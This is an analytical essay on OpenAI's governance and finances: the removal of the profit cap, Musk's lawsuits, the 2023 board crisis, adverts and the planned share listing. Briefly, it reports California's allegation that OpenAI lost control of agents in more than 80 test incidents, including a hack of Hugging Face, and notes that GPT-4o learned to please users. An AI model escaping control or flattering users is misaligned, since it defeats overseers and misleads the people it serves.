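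In an interview published on 15 September, the day Services Australia confirmed the flaw, Altman said that AI companies should report and investigate serious accidents more openly. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) also reports him saying that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. The public did not yet know about the Medicare breach. There are good reasons not to publicise a security flaw until its owner has fixed it, but they do not apply to the month when OpenAI had not yet told the owner.

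California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena on the 30th to compel it to provide information. According to the complaint he filed on 16 November, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had made only 27 of these public.

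### Who answers for the harm

At the 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Durbin cited Altman's remark about immunity on Swisher's podcast and asked what the country had learned from Section 230. Altman wanted a new framework and said companies like his bore "a lot of responsibility", as did the people who used their tools or built on them. When Senator Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue, Altman first said the question was beyond his legal expertise, then agreed that companies needed clear responsibility. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a federal right to sue, asking "Why don't we just let people sue you?", according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*.

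People have sued OpenAI under older laws. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued for wrongful death in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied causing his death, blamed misuse of the product, and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over deaths. Altman's rule about the last person to touch a model does not help OpenAI in the Raine case, because it applies to people who alter a model and Raine was using ChatGPT as OpenAI supplied it.

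Bonta's suit is an even clearer case, because the attack on Hugging Face involved no outside user. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights the community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responds that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since. Similar escapes at other labs are a reason to sue those labs as well.

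The civil penalties may matter little. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, they would owe about $400,000. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer it found OpenAI had misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged practices and a court order to stop them. Such an order would be closer to binding regulation than anything OpenAI has accepted voluntarily.

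Meanwhile OpenAI has supported limits on liability. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This falls short of full immunity, and Altman had told Swisher that he saw the case for limits. But the bill would protect companies against claims for the catastrophes he has described as the main danger of AI, including those a company caused through ordinary carelessness.

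### From a world regulator to a speed limit

AI inspectors would have a harder job than the IAEA's inspectors. Enriched uranium is hard to make and can be counted, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes. At the 2023 hearing, Altman proposed starting with the hardware. He told senators that the idea "sounds naive", but that few chips were good enough for the largest models and the United States had power over the companies supplying them. He said Washington could therefore set standards that other countries would have to work with. When Graham raised China, Altman accepted that the arrangement need not be a world organisation as long as its controls had global effect.

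No such body exists. The nearest thing OpenAI has joined is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

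Altman has put more effort into agreements between companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, backed the call. Amodei wanted the government to exempt safety talks from competition law, but Altman said the work did not need to wait for an exemption. The Associated Press reported that within days chatbot subscribers had sued the companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal pact.

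On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI's abilities. OpenAI therefore held some version of this view before it lobbied against SB 1047, which is the best evidence that Altman's interest in restraint is more than a response to the events of 2026.

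The proposal requires a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Scaling laws forecast this kind of prediction error, so developers would now determine when to stop from the same curve that convinced Altman that AGI was within reach.

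Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and lead author of the 2020 paper that set out those laws for language models, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that relying on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. His case is strong, because by 2022 even small language models were better than people at predicting the next word but worse at nearly everything else. Kaplan still published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

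## Musk's criticism and the end of the profit cap

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. On 17 February 2023 he complained on Twitter that he had meant the company to be an open-source charity and a counterweight to Google, and that it had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Altman told Swisher that this charge was mostly untrue.

Altman partly agreed with Musk about secrecy, though. According to New York magazine's transcript, he said that OpenAI no longer open-sourced everything and had been wrong to do so at the start. It had published CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and helped set off the boom in AI image-making, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It kept GPT-4's weights private for the safety reasons he had already given. Musk was right that OpenAI's best models were closed, and they still are. His own company has done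 much the same. In August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, an outdated model, but not those of the newer Grok 4.

Musk had tweeted that he was confused about how a charity to which he gave about $100 million had become a $30 billion business. Altman answered the charge of profiteering by pointing to the profit cap and the nonprofit's control. No donor had been willing to pay for larger models, but he said that if someone offered "tens of billions of dollars of nonprofit capital", OpenAI could still make that work. Fortune (2023) notes that doubts later arose about the size of Musk's donation, but even $100 million is less than 1% of what Microsoft had agreed to invest. The lack of donors is a good reason to take investors' money, but it doesn't settle how much investors should be allowed to earn.

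Altman said Microsoft did not even have a seat on OpenAI's board. The two companies sometimes sold the same models to the same customers, which didn't bother him because "we don't need to squeeze out every dollar".

Altman spoke more kindly of Musk than Musk had of him, though he did call him a jerk. He said Musk "really does care about a good future with AGI" and was under great stress about it. Musk was also becoming a competitor. He had registered a new company, xAI, two weeks before the interview and announced it in July. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'* (Prakash, 2023) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Musk had offered to run OpenAI and walked away when the others refused. This gives Musk an obvious motive for attacking the company, but his charges could still be true.

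### How the cap worked

When OpenAI (2019) announced the cap, it said its first outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own any return beyond that. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor and expected to set lower limits in later rounds, when the risk would be smaller. Investors and employees also had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.

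So there was never a single cap. Swisher asked Altman three times for the figure. He said it varied as OpenAI raised more money, and then, "I truly don't know off the top of my head." That was a poor answer from someone who had just offered the cap as his defence. He had known the figure roughly in 2021, when he said the multiple was down to single digits. Microsoft's terms seem to fit that. Fahrutdinov, citing Bloomberg's account of court documents, reports that Microsoft aimed to get $92 billion from an investment of about $13 billion, roughly seven times its money.

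Later in 2023, The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rule so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, the cap doubles in less than four years and is about six times as high after ten. An investment that started below its cap and grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it, so the change weakened the cap well before OpenAI removed it.

### Ordinary shares

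In December 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it wanted a more conventional structure because its existing one made it harder to raise money (Fortune, 2024). It first planned to take control away from the nonprofit. After protests and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said in May 2025 that it would keep the nonprofit in control but still remove the profit cap.

Altman said the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is hard to reconcile with the Swisher interview, in which he said the cap was for the case where OpenAI built AGI with a big lead over everyone else. Without such a lead, the cap would cost investors little or nothing, so they would have no need to remove it. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, makes this objection and concludes that investors had begun to think OpenAI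 might reach its caps.

OpenAI's better argument was that it needed cash. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of its nonprofit governance, and investors could have demanded $26.6 billion back if it had not restructured. The economist Luigi Zingales replied that capping returns at 100 times an investor's money hardly prevents anyone from raising funds. He is right about that cap, but later investors had much lower ones.

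The change took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% on that date, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%. All hold ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares it receives increases with the size of the rise.

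Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. The total that investors could earn under their caps was not public, so the figures below use a made-up total of $500 billion. They also assume that the whole value of the business is paid out at once, and they leave out the warrant and dilution (the shrinking of existing stakes when a company issues new shares).

| Value of the business | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
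|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

Under the cap, the nonprofit gets whatever is left after investors have taken their $500 billion. With shares, it gets 26% of the total value. The two amounts are equal when the total value is about $676 billion, which gives the nonprofit about $176 billion either way. If the caps actually came to more than $500 billion, the break-even value would be higher.

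OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so the Foundation did well at that valuation. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. Altman had admitted to Swisher that, under the cap, the nonprofit would not get much unless OpenAI was very successful.

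But a right to everything above $500 billion would also have been valuable in October 2025, because the company was growing quickly. By June 2026 it was valued at $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). At that valuation, the hypothetical cap would have left the nonprofit $352 billion, while a 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion. The Foundation's actual percentage may also have fallen since October 2025, as new investors bought shares.

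The nonprofit gave up the most in the scenario for which OpenAI had designed the cap, where AGI makes the company extremely valuable. Obsolete uses an estimate that puts the company's value in that scenario at $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit nearly all of it. The warrant would make up some of the difference, but OpenAI has not said how much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the deal the greatest theft in human history. His claim assumes that OpenAI will become worth trillions, which its leaders have said for years is possible.

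The cap may also have affected how investors behaved. Anyone who had reached it would have gained nothing from more profit and had no reason to push for it. Now every shareholder gains from more profit, and so does the Foundation. Musk's phrase "maximum-profit" was an exaggeration in 2023, but OpenAI has since removed the cap that Altman cited to rebut it.

### Who controls OpenAI?

Altman told Swisher that OpenAI's structure let it make "very different decisions" from most companies. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

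The directors could do this without asking investors because, as Fortune (2023) explained, the business belonged to a charity. The news surprised Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, as Altman had said. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was livid. He told Swisher in On With Kara Swisher (2023) that OpenAI should have consulted him.

By then Microsoft had offered Altman a job running a new AI lab. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him, and many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had full legal power over the company but could not use it against employees free to leave and a rich investor ready to hire them.

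This was not a clear test of whether OpenAI's mission could prevail over financial interests. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal later attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to worries about safety or finances. The directors also explained their decision very badly. If they had found a dangerous model and said so, more of the staff might have supported them, though employees with shares to sell had a financial reason not to.

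The 2025 agreements are meant to strengthen the nonprofit's control. Under the terms that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, only the Foundation can appoint the directors of the business. It can also remove them, though the critics' group Not For Private Gain points out that this right is not exclusive. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it restricts the Foundation's rights.

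These are real powers, and the duty to ignore profit on safety questions is unusual for a company. But the Foundation is supposed to oversee the business, and when the deal closed, all of its directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the business's board. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Obsolete also reports that three of the directors OpenAI counts as independent run businesses that buy from it or could profit from its work. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the overlap matters less than it seems, because the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

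In September 2026 the same critics set out what OpenAI should include in the first report it had to publish under the new arrangements, so that the public could judge whether the company was keeping to its mission (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

### Microsoft's share

Musk put his point about Microsoft more carefully in May 2023, when he told CNBC he worried that it "may be more in control" than OpenAI's leaders realised. The events of November made that version look more plausible. Nadella told Swisher, "We are below them, above them, around them," and said Microsoft had the rights, people and computers to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

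Still, Microsoft couldn't prevent Altman's dismissal, and it had to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff because it couldn't give OpenAI's board orders. Its influence came from its contract and from the money and computing power OpenAI needed. Before the restructuring, Microsoft had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI could not restructure without its consent. Afterwards, it held a stake worth about $135 billion, slightly larger than the Foundation's, but without the Foundation's right to choose directors.

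OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. The two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026, which left OpenAI freer to work with Amazon and Google. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) relays a report by The Information that these payments are now capped. Fahrutdinov adds that the cap could save OpenAI about $97 billion by 2030. The cap again limits what an investor can take from OpenAI, but the savings go to all its shareholders, whereas the old profit cap sent the excess to the charity.

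### Musk in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of enriching themselves at the expense of the charity he had helped to fund. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the for-profit structure, and he asked for $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI answered that his donations had come without conditions and that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had known this and was suing because he could not have the company to himself.

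The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. She said so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

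According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. If the harm Musk complained of had happened before then, he had sued too late. OpenAI won because he had. The jurors answered no other questions, and the court never decided whether Musk's claims were right. Musk nevertheless wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

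Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. An appeal may not settle much. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* suggests that the judges would probably consider only a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. It also argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a charity to its purpose. Enforcement then falls to the two attorneys general, who have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks their conditions.

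xAI has a separate case against OpenAI, over trade secrets. A different judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to take any, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. xAI filed its arguments for an appeal in August, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The outcome will have no bearing on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

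### Adverts and a share listing

In 2023 OpenAI made its money from a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription and from businesses that paid for its models by usage. Swisher thought the internet would have been less "evil" if it had started with subscriptions, and called advertising its "original sin". Altman said he was excited to see whether OpenAI could build a mass business without advertising. "We've made the bet not to do that," he said, but added that he was not opposed to adverts. In May 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that adverts were "a last resort".

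OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, to American adults who used the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. It promised that the adverts would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. Altman had called his policy a bet and left himself room to change it, so he didn't break a promise. Adverts also help pay for access for people who cannot afford a subscription, which is a fair argument from a company that says it wants AI to benefit everyone.

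Swisher's objection still applies even if advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers. A subscriber who pays $20 costs OpenAI more by using ChatGPT all day, but a user who sees adverts may bring in more money by staying longer. This could give OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT hard to stop using, and the company had already found with GPT-4o how easily a chatbot learns to please people.

OpenAI also moved towards selling shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but said that it had not decided when to go ahead and that some things were easier to do as a private company. It was losing money, and O'Brien quotes an analyst who saw few other places where it could find the capital it needed. Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reports that Altman told Fortune in September that he would not rush. The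 National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the delay to his worries about safety.

Money may also have been a factor. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had expected. If the listing goes ahead, the public will be able to buy shares in a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests whenever safety is at stake. Shareholders will then have a financial reason to dispute whether a particular decision involves safety.
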